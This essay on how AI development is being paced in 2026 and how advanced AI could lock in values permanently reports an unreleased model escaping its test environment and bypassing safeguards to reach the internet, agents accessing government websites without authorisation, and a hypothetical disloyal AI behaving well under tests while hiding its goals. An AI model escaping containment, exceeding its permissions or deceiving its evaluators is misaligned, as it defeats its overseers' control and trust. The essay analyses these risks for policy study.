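According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many people in the industry believe that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

The events of 2026 only partly fit this description, because companies did slow down alone. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI paused training again in September, after a model got around its security safeguards to reach the internet. The August pause can't have stopped all training for long, since OpenAI had training to pause again about five weeks later. OpenAI also held back a finished model,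 GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models from November to January, though it had no incident of its own to respond to. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models (those at the leading edge of capability) and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

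Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones, although he had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. If each generation takes six months to build, a 14-day wait would lengthen that by about 8%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by about a third to a half. These figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may be extended, so the shorter wait doesn't prove that competition ruled out the longer one.

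A leading company can evidently delay for several weeks without losing its lead, but none has yet tried a delay long enough for rivals to overtake it.

Amodei hopes that competition can also encourage caution, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice, and he compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. If he's right, a firm can redirect the industry without anyone's agreement. But his evidence is his own experience of hiring. Rivals also have much less reason to copy practices that would lose them their lead than ones that attract staff.

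### Which rules bind anyone

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories at its launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, and Willison later gave a figure of 1,324. The letter isn't binding, and Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asks for ways to coordinate in future and doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step in the direction the signatories wanted, but there is no good evidence that the letter caused it.

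The September White House pact calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) confirms that it creates no legally binding rules. Anthropic had already promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, so the pact changed nothing there, though it may have made the idea easier for others to accept.

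State laws do bind the companies, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes two of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Several of these companies already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the main change is that they can no longer quietly drop them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and will require incident reports within 72 hours. So far New York has only opened registration. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Neither law limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one.

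Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law that would go further. It would require companies to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. It would also limit how quickly they could use AI to improve AI, and let the government block risky training. Congress has passed no such law, so the proposal has so far changed only what Anthropic does. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside the company. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Dave Karpf, by contrast, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that regulation shapes what firms find profitable, but asks why the company that is winning the race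 should write the rules for it.

On the same day as Amodei's proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before going past each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This proposal doesn't bind anyone either, and it needs a measure of capability that rivals would accept. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic published its own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If companies had to stop at a number, they would have a strong incentive to find abilities that the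 number doesn't capture.

President Trump said on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that month, he had said he didn't mind guardrails. His statement has no legal force, but he could veto a bill that regulates AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. To override a veto, they would need two-thirds of the votes in each house, which would require the support of many Republicans.

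Deliberate steering in 2026 therefore consists mostly of promises, proposals and disclosure requirements. The clearest binding decisions about particular models came from officials who used export controls to delay them, and those delays lasted weeks.

### Companies that plan their models' values

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase described firms as places where a manager's instructions replace market prices. AI companies plan how their product will behave when it has to choose between conflicting aims, which few earlier firms could do.

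In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only way to succeed is to get round the rules. The draft is a private company's attempt to plan its models' values. Microsoft did not use it in training, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

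Other companies write their own rules, and customers choose among the resulting models. A model that stops when its rules block a task will sometimes finish less work than a rival that carries on anyway. If buyers notice the unfinished work more than the broken rules, competition will favour the less careful model, however well Microsoft writes its own rules.

Companies also don't always get the behaviour they plan for. OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent but did not meet the company's standard on unauthorised behaviour.

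Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a private choice can alter a capability. To limit misuse, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain Moonshot could have made, and the new model still scored 48 points higher than the old one.

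This effect is real and wasn't technologically inevitable, but it's small compared with the improvement between generations. It also may not last, because Moonshot published the weights in November, and anyone with enough computing power and the missing material could try to train the ability back in. To keep dangerous skills out of everyone's hands, a company would need its competitors and its own users to make the same choice.

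### One project or several

If competition stops companies from slowing down, merging them might solve the problem. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea of merging AI projects in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024).

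A single Western project would end the race between Western companies. It could also pool their chips and researchers, which might give it a longer lead over China and more time for safety work. But Hadshar and Davidson think the effect on the race with China is unclear. A large American project might persuade China's government that it had to start one too, and the Western project might use its longer lead to develop AI faster.

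They reach a similar conclusion about security. A single project would have fewer places to guard, and the government could spend more on guarding them. But a project that held everything would be a more tempting target, and the government could help several companies with security without merging them.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident about how centralising AI development would affect the concentration of power. With several projects, customers and staff can move to a rival, and each company has AI systems good enough to scrutinise or counter what another does. A single project would remove these checks and tie the most capable AI closely to one government. A small group that controlled the project might be able to take control of the country. Mainly for this reason, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising would be a mistake. OpenAI also argues in its November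 proposal that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, though it has a commercial interest in that view.

Competition between companies is a weak safeguard if they are all dangerous in the same way. Amodei himself, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres and the best models and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Bostrom's argument gives little support to a single Western project either. He thought that only a singleton could control evolution. A Western project with a Chinese rival would not be a singleton, so it would concentrate power at home without ending the competition with China.

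The number of projects might also fall to one without anyone deciding it should. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead, and AI assistance then lets it advance twice as fast as its rivals for a year. It would make 24 months of progress at their pace, so its lead would grow from 3 months to 15. The lead would grow this much only if the rivals didn't speed up too, and at present it seems likely that they would. Google DeepMind, for instance, also credited self-improvement for its latest model's gains. But Hadshar and Davidson's preferred arrangement of several balanced projects may still need active support from governments, since competition doesn't guarantee it will last.

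### If institutions set the pace

All of this assumes that the companies building AI largely determine its effect on society. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable AI becomes. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a large and growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits METR's findings about judgement.

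If Kapoor and colleagues are right, many more people steer AI development than the chief executives who are usually named. A hospital that decides which AI diagnoses a doctor must confirm helps choose the outcome, as does a court that decides who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Kapoor and colleagues therefore urge governments to reform institutions and to make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

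Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, agrees that institutions are slow, and compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about the effect of this slowness. It gives people time to choose if AI can't change much until institutions adopt it, but leaves them exposed if AI can act before then.

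The answer probably differs between uses. A health service has to approve an AI system, pay for it and retrain its staff before the system can treat anyone. But OpenAI's agents got into government websites without anyone having to adopt anything. Adoption is also unusually quick in AI research, because the companies that build the models also use them and can change their own procedures in days.

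Slow adoption isn't necessarily deliberate. Many institutions could each decide carefully and still produce a result that none of them wanted, as in the argument about gradual disempowerment. Kapoor and colleagues' reforms would count as steering only if somebody looked at their combined effect and could change it.

### What a few years cannot show

ChatGPT is four years old, and most of the decisions described here are less than six months old. These decisions show that companies can delay a model or alter its abilities, but the competition argument relies on small, steady advantages that need far more time to have much effect.

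It's also hard to know what would have happened without Anthropic's six-week delay. The delay may have prevented an accident, or it may only have postponed the same model. As of December 2026, no one can tell whether it made a permanent difference.

The AI companies, like neighbouring towns in a persistence study, are not independent of one another. They hire from the same small group of researchers and watch one another closely, so calls for a slowdown from several of them within a few months count as little more than one event. The same is true if several of them abandon that position.

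Observers could learn more over the next few years by watching what happens when a company loses its lead by being cautious. If all the leading companies adopted a 90-day wait in 2027 and kept to it until 2030, that would be good evidence that rivals can coordinate while their leaders know each other and broadly agree about the danger. It would be much weaker evidence that those leaders' successors, or companies that don't exist yet, would keep waiting in 2060.

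## How advanced technology could make one outcome permanent

Agreements often weaken when the people who made them retire or die, and rulers who tried to determine the long-term future have had the same problem. Akhenaten, a pharaoh of the fourteenth century BC, stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and gave his monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death the old religion gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, uses both examples but argues that AGI could remove most of the causes of such failures.

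Lasting a million years is a demanding target. If an institution has the same probability p of collapsing in every year, even odds of surviving that long require:

(1 − p)^1,000,000 = 1/2, so p ≈ ln 2 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000007

The yearly risk therefore has to be about 0.7 in a million. A regime with a 1% yearly risk has even odds of lasting only 69 years, and its risk would have to fall by a factor of about 14,000 to reach that level.

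### Why regimes and values have changed

Every ruler so far has eventually had to hand over power, and successors often want something different. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, and long life alone would not make a regime last.

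New generations also replace old ones, and parents and schools pass on values imperfectly. New technology changes values too. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. Rivals can end a regime by force, as the Spanish and their local allies did when the Aztec empire was about a century old. They can also end one by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A regime's own soldiers may also overthrow it, or stand aside while others do.

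Natural disasters matter over very long periods. Ord estimates that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation this century, or about one in a million per year. If that risk stayed the same, civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years, even if people never harmed it themselves.

### Storing values and keeping copies

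Finnveden and colleagues assume that somebody has built AGI. They don't assume superintelligence, and they accept that the technology needed for extreme stability might take longer to develop than AGI.

A group that wants to fix a set of values has to record them in enough detail to settle cases that nobody has thought of yet. Written texts do this poorly. The Bible still influences billions of people, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they think of gene editing. An AI system could question the group about thousands of borderline cases and record their answers. If people learn to emulate human brains on computers, an institution could store emulations of its founders and consult them. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of interpreting what they wrote. The stored values could be narrow,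 such as reverence for one religion, or open-ended, such as a rule that future generations must make their decisions democratically.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values are too complex, and too often implicit, for anyone to turn them into a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. This is a good objection to a plan that depends on such a formula, but a weaker one to storing a whole mind, which can hold values nobody has written down. However, it would also be harder to check whether a copy of that mind still had the right values if they were never written down.

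Keeping the stored information intact is the easiest part. Suppose a computer keeps several copies of each piece of data, regularly compares them, and resets any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong between checks, the majority will be wrong with probability:

- with three copies: about 3 in a million
- with five copies: about 1 in 100 million

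Engineers have more efficient methods than simple repetition, but with these too, a modest increase in storage makes errors far rarer. An institution can protect itself against fires and earthquakes by keeping copies at different sites. Suppose it has six sites, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces lost sites at the end of the year. The chance of losing all six in the same year is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion, so the chance of this happening within a million years is about one in a million.

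Both calculations assume that failures are independent. An earthquake in Chile does not cause one in Japan, but a world war could destroy every site, as could a faulty software update that the institution sent to all of them. Finnveden and colleagues therefore conclude only that it would take a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action to wipe out the information.

### AI systems that keep the same goals

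Even if an institution stores its values perfectly, someone must still act on them. Past rulers relied on officials and soldiers who had their own ambitions, but an institution with AGI could give this work to AI systems that pursue the institution's goals. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems reliably, as OpenAI found when some of its agents exceeded their instructions.

Finnveden and colleagues expect that, with enough time and effort, people could work out how to give AI systems the goals they intend. They also point out that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. The AI systems could be about as capable as humans, and their goals would only have to be close to the intended ones. An institution that dominated the world could also ban less carefully built systems. Its own systems wouldn't have to compete with those, so it could spend years examining each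 one.

That last point holds only if the state has already beaten or absorbed every rival. A state that still faced a serious competitor would be under pressure to shorten its checks, as AI companies are now. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if nobody solves the problem of unintended goals before AI becomes powerful, AI systems with such goals will take over, rather than ordinary politics continuing. That outcome could also be permanent, though nobody would have chosen it.

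Even a well-built AI system's goals might change over time. Error correction keeps a computer from making mistakes, but it wouldn't prevent a change in goals that came from processing new information correctly. Human values seem to be a loose collection of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that new experiences can shift, and the values of AI systems may turn out to be similar.

The main safeguard is to check new systems against the original. For a difficult decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgement. To keep the briefing from determining the answer, the institution could brief several copies in different ways and let them argue. It could reset systems with routine jobs to their original state every day. Systems that need long experience could work under the supervision of less experienced copies,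 which have had less opportunity to drift.

Testers could also put a successor system through simulated crises to see whether it betrays the institution. But a disloyal system might behave well until it saw something the testers could not fake, such as the solution to a mathematical problem too hard for them to solve. The institution would then need a way to read the system's goals from its internal workings, or have to watch it closely whenever anything unprecedented happened.

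A majority vote works well against random drift. If eleven AI judges each have an independent 5% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have is about 6 in a million. Voting doesn't help if they all share the same flaw. Suppose the institution's goal is to maximise happiness, and someone argues that a new kind of mind is twice as happy using the same resources. If the argument is wrong but convinces every copy of the original AI, the institution will spend its resources on the wrong thing, and every copy that checks the decision will approve it.

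An institution could protect itself by keeping its AI systems away from philosophy, or by stopping technological progress so that fewer new questions arose. Finnveden and colleagues mention both options and hope that few institutions would choose to stop philosophy. Stopping technological progress too early would eventually destroy the institution, because the ageing sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years and the institution would have no way to leave.

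This is the least certain part of their argument, as they acknowledge. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

### Disasters and rebels

A society run by AI would be much harder to destroy than a human one. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly because dust blocks the sunlight for several years and crops fail. Computers do not need food, and they could run on nuclear power or stored energy. Biological diseases would not affect them, although computer viruses might.

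Rebels would face an institution that does not depend on them for anything. A general strike can bring down a government that relies on its workers, but not one whose AI systems run the power stations and the army. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the same loss of leverage, but here the institution would use it deliberately.

The institution could also watch everybody. Finnveden and colleagues calculated in 2022 that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person under constant surveillance. The price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost per person would fall to about $400 a year after three decades. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons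 of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control.

They are less sure about hacking, because a flaw in one centralised system could do damage everywhere at once. They also make an exception for alien civilisations, which could be stronger than any institution from Earth. The models they rely on suggest that a first encounter is probably billions of years away.

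Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by not changing at all. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Both claims assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution, or that one power has already won.

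### How values could last without a guardian

MacAskill also describes several mechanisms that need no AI guardian. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The regime would have faced no succession crisis or coup, so Sandberg's finding that ageing matters little to dictators would not apply to it. Biological immortality would protect a regime less, because a ruler who does not age can still lose power to rivals.

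People could also pass on their values by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen. A dictator who designed every subject to sincerely support the regime would not need secret police. The same technology could freeze the values of a democracy. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas win mainly because their opponents die and a new generation grows up with the ideas. If morality improves the same way, parents and companies that gave every new mind the accepted views of the day would unintentionally end that improvement.

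People may also learn to edit their own minds. A believer could make their faith immune to evidence, or a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Some changes would remove any reason to undo them, as when someone makes themselves obey a religious teacher and want to go on obeying.

New technology could stop disrupting societies if inventors ran out of major things to invent. MacAskill calls this technological maturity. Better forecasting would also help rulers avoid mistakes. If power became concentrated in one country or person, competition between states would stop too.

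Several powers could instead bind one another with a treaty. It would be very hard to break if they built their armies and police forces from AI systems that enforced it, provided that each could verify the others' systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that advanced AI could let a single country make a commitment it could never withdraw, such as a promise to retaliate against a nuclear attack even if doing so would greatly harm it. Such commitments might solve the commitment problem that Assadi describes, but they could also make a bad bargain permanent.

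### Who gets the stars

MacAskill thinks it more likely than not, though he isn't confident, that star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer. An attacker would have to move its forces across many light years, and the defenders could probably see them coming. The attacker would know only where its targets had been years earlier, so the defenders could evade it by moving them at random. They could also surround their system with dust, because hitting even a tiny particle at close to the speed of light causes a violent explosion. If they were about to lose, they could threaten to destroy everything of value.

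*MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a study of deterrence between civilisations in different star systems, assumes instead that no defence can be certain to work every time. An imperfect defence can still discourage conquest, though. The paper adds that distance makes promises hard to verify, so two civilisations might struggle to trust each other. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that interstellar expansion will always take a lot of resources under the known laws of physics, and far more if the colonisers have to fight for occupied places. It concludes that nobody should treat such expansion as the default, which casts doubt on whether there will be a rush to claim the stars.

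*Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that information sent from outside might harm a settlement that no weapon could reach. MacAskill notes that secure borders alone would not keep a society's values from changing, because ideas can spread without conquest.

If defence is strong, however, the original division of the stars could last indefinitely. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would keep most of the resources. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners might later trade or give away star systems, but what they had to trade would still depend on the original division.

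This could start soon after an explosion in AI capability. MacAskill estimates that the sun's total output over a few minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy and to every other galaxy they can reach. Resources within the solar system might matter even earlier. The sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country that captured a thousandth of that output would have about a million times the energy Earth receives, and could outgrow every other country without fighting any of them.

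### Lock-in escape velocity

A group could hold power for a million years by extending its rule in stages. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who will very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to find ways of staying for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after a similar idea about ageing, that people could live indefinitely once medicine extended their life expectancy by more than a year every year.

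Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the periods of control double in length, starting from ten years. Seventeen periods then last:

10 × (2¹⁷ − 1) = 1,310,710 years

If the regime has a 10% risk of losing power in each period, its chance of surviving all seventeen is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. By comparison, a regime with a 10% risk every ten years that never fell would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting even a thousand years.

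Now suppose the risk starts at 10% and halves with each new period:

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

The regime's chance of survival never falls below about 81%, however many periods follow. Nearly nine-tenths of the total risk comes in the first three periods, which last 70 years.

The two cases differ because of a condition MacAskill gives in a footnote. A regime has a chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risk of ending falls faster than in inverse proportion to its age. With a constant 10% risk per period, the yearly risk only halves each time the regime's age doubles, which is just too slow. Its chance of survival keeps shrinking and is about 6% after a billion years.

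These percentages are only illustrations, and no historical regime provides evidence for a risk that keeps halving. Regimes sometimes become more secure as they age, but a new technology or a strong new rival can undo this. The idea is most plausible for a world government whose technology keeps strengthening its control faster than it creates new dangers. The idea also shows that the decisive step could come early, before anyone had the means to make a regime permanent.

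### Permanence with and without a plan

These mechanisms differ in whether somebody has to intend the lasting result.

| Mechanism | Needs a long-term plan? | What people may want instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced constitution | Yes | – |
| World dictatorship | No | To win a war or stay in power |
| Designed successors | No | Agreeable children or useful products |
| Immortality | No | To go on living |
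| Self-modification | No | To prove their loyalty |
| Technological maturity | No | To make the next invention |
| First-come claims to star systems | No | More resources |

An AI-enforced constitution is the strongest form of deliberate steering, but the result might still surprise its founders if the AI misinterpreted their intentions.

First-come claims to resources in space are the clearest example of unplanned development with a permanent result. Suppose several companies and governments send out probes to acquire resources without thinking about the next million years. A lucky discovery that puts one of them a few months ahead could give it most of the reachable stars. That division of power would be accidental, even though each owner had planned its own probes. Even people who design the allocation rules carefully could overlook how those rules affect who holds power later.

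AI systems could lock in values in a similarly careless way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that AI systems may perpetuate the moral defects of the present if their designers do not let them keep learning what society values. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that values built into the AI systems governments use to allocate resources could outlast the moral views they came from. A government can replace its software, so old values in a benefits system are not necessarily permanent. They could become permanent if the people who might object had lost all power over the system, or had grown up believing what it told them.

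Finnveden and colleagues think values might even stabilise by default if no major technology is left to invent, people no longer die of old age, anyone can easily give AI systems any goal, and those systems are equally good at gaining power whatever their goal is. The last condition would stop competition from favouring some values over others. Shulman and Christiano's patient altruists would meet it, but people who value leisure every day would not.

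If competition outlasted the other sources of change, the result could be Bostrom's world of endless work. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, calls this "predictable competitive dynamics". He thinks attack from outside is harder for technology to eliminate than ageing or disorder. A few powers might still end the competition by dividing the galaxy and agreeing not to attack one another.

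The American constitution's influence on the long-term future could be partly planned and partly accidental. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have influenced the very long run. The liberal values they wrote into the constitution have survived in a modified form for over two centuries, while the country grew powerful. If the United States is the first to build superintelligence, and AI systems then enforce institutions based on those values worldwide, the founders would have steered the far future in a direction they wanted.

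The American founders wanted their constitution to last. They made it hard to amend, and they barred any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. But they knew nothing about AI, and they could not have foreseen most of the wars, migrations and inventions that made the country powerful. Nobody in 1787 had good reason to expect the founders' values to govern other star systems. The founders also protected the slave trade until 1808, and later Americans had to fight a civil war to end slavery. If liberal values last, the founders, the people who revised their work, and luck will all deserve some of the credit.

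### Whether distant settlements would stay the same

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a settlement on one side that asked the other for advice would wait about 200,000 years for an answer. Finnveden and colleagues cite a 1998 paper in which Hanson imagined colonists who vary and compete, and those who spread fastest take over. They expect a different outcome if each expedition carries an exact copy of the original values. Settlements that later met could resolve any differences by a procedure both had stored from the beginning.

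The reply is correct but incomplete. A settlement that carries the original AI can consult it without sending messages, but distance removes another safeguard, since nobody nearby can correct a settlement in which every system has gone wrong. If there are a billion settlements, and each has a one in a million chance of drifting, about a thousand will drift. These are unimportant if every other settlement can defend itself, but if conquest is easy, one aggressive settlement might overturn the rest.

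A civilisation that only wanted to outlive the sun could avoid much of this by staying in a few neighbouring star systems, where messages would take a few years to arrive. But it would have to stop anyone else from going further, or accept that other civilisations might develop outside its control.

### Whether anyone would do it

None of this shows that people will use the technology. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would be willing to build an institution whose goals they could not later change. If moral reflection leads to similar conclusions everywhere, institutions that kept thinking about ethics would come to agree, and only those that refused to think about it would stay different.

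A world dictator might also change their mind and decide to share power, or spend a century studying moral philosophy. MacAskill considers such a change less likely than in an open society, because a dictator never has to listen to critics. He adds that the people most likely to become dictators are also more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. A wise dictator is possible, but getting one would depend on who happened to win power.

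There are several reasons to expect somebody to try to entrench their values. Rulers have often tried with much weaker tools. In the early thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. People with better aims might try to entrench theirs out of fear, since leaving the future open risks leaving it to fascists. Self-interest could also be enough. If AI compressed centuries of upheaval into a few years, leaders might need extraordinarily stable institutions just to live out their natural lives in safety. Making those institutions last even longer might then take little extra effort.

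Karnofsky argues that an open society can become closed at any time, but one that chooses lock-in may never open again. If the chance of somebody imposing a permanent order were 0.1% each year, the cumulative chance would be 63% after a thousand years and more than 99% after five thousand.

An open society could try to reduce that yearly chance, for example by preventing any group from gaining too much power. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a society that kept the chance very low forever would already have made one feature of the world stable. This is right under their definition, but the definition then covers very different worlds, including one in which people can still change almost everything except the rule that keeps their choices open.

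Disagreement is probably a bigger obstacle to a planned lock-in than cost, because the great powers would have to agree on one set of values or a compromise between several. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that they could jointly build an AI to enforce such a compromise. Each power would first need to verify that the others had not built a secret loyalty into the AI, and nobody can do that yet.

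## When decisive influence is possible

If technology can make one outcome permanent, people who live shortly before that happens may have far more influence than almost anyone else. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people today were in roughly this position, writing in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He expected humanity to soon have even greater power to transform itself and its surroundings. If it acted wisely for a few centuries, he argued, it would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy.

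Parfit gave almost no argument for his claim that we live at the hinge of history. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, identifies two views that would support it. One is that humanity has gained the means to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom to avoid doing so. The other is that some technology, most likely AI, will soon let whoever controls it lock in their values indefinitely. Neither view is enough if people can't do anything about the danger.

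### Spending now or saving

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much good a unit of resources can be expected to do if spent directly at that time. Money invested at 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the investment grows one percentage point a year faster than the world economy, the investor's share of the economy rises about sevenfold over that period. Waiting two centuries loses very little if civilisation lasts for millions of years, so someone who cares mainly about the far future has a strong reason to save unless today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

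How influential someone is depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of later history, but had no way of knowing it, would not count as influential. "Saving" also includes recruiting people who share one's aims and will act on them later.

### A very low starting probability

MacAskill's first argument against Parfit's claim is that, before looking at any evidence, people should treat themselves as randomly chosen from everyone who will ever live. If humanity settles 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people could still be born. The chance that a given person is among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance would be one in 100 million.

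Suppose someone starts from 1 in 100 million and ends up thinking the probability is 1 in 10. The odds have gone from 1 to 99,999,999 to 1 to 9, so the evidence must have multiplied them by:

99,999,999 / 9 ≈ 11.1 million

MacAskill gives 10 million, which is the ratio of the two probabilities rather than the odds. He compares this with a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.05), which under reasonable assumptions roughly triples the odds in favour of a hypothesis. He doubts that informal arguments about the future should carry much more weight than that, let alone 3 million times as much. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper repeats the comparison.

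Parfit's claim needs evidence that multiplies its odds by 10 million. Fifteen independent trials would be enough if each multiplied the odds by 3, since together they would multiply them by 3¹⁵ ≈ 14.3 million. Dividing 10 million by 3 gives the mistaken figure of 3 million trials, because it treats the results as adding rather than multiplying. Fifteen trials is still a lot of evidence for a claim that nobody can test by experiment, and the arguments for it share many assumptions, so their effects on the odds don't multiply as those of separate trials would.

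Ordinary evidence can overcome very low starting probabilities. A newspaper that prints the winning lottery number can convince a ticket holder that this number won, even though its chance of winning was 1 in 100 million. MacAskill accepts this, but thinks the hinge claim, that we live at the most important time ever, is more like dealing a pack of cards in perfect order. Anyone who saw that would suspect that nobody had shuffled the pack. People who arrive at the hinge claim should likewise suspect a mistake in their reasoning.

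His historical example is Li Si, an adviser in the Chinese state of Qin, who urged his ruler to conquer the neighbouring states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Qin unified China in 221 BC. The dynasty fell about fifteen years later, but emperors went on ruling China, with interruptions, until 1912. Although Li Si was wrong about his dynasty, he had a point about the importance of the moment.

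### Whether we are a random sample

The starting probability depends heavily on how one sets up the question. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points out that MacAskill's version assumes humanity will survive and spread to the stars. If we knew this version was true, preventing extinction would not be urgent. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that survival is in doubt and depends on what people do now.

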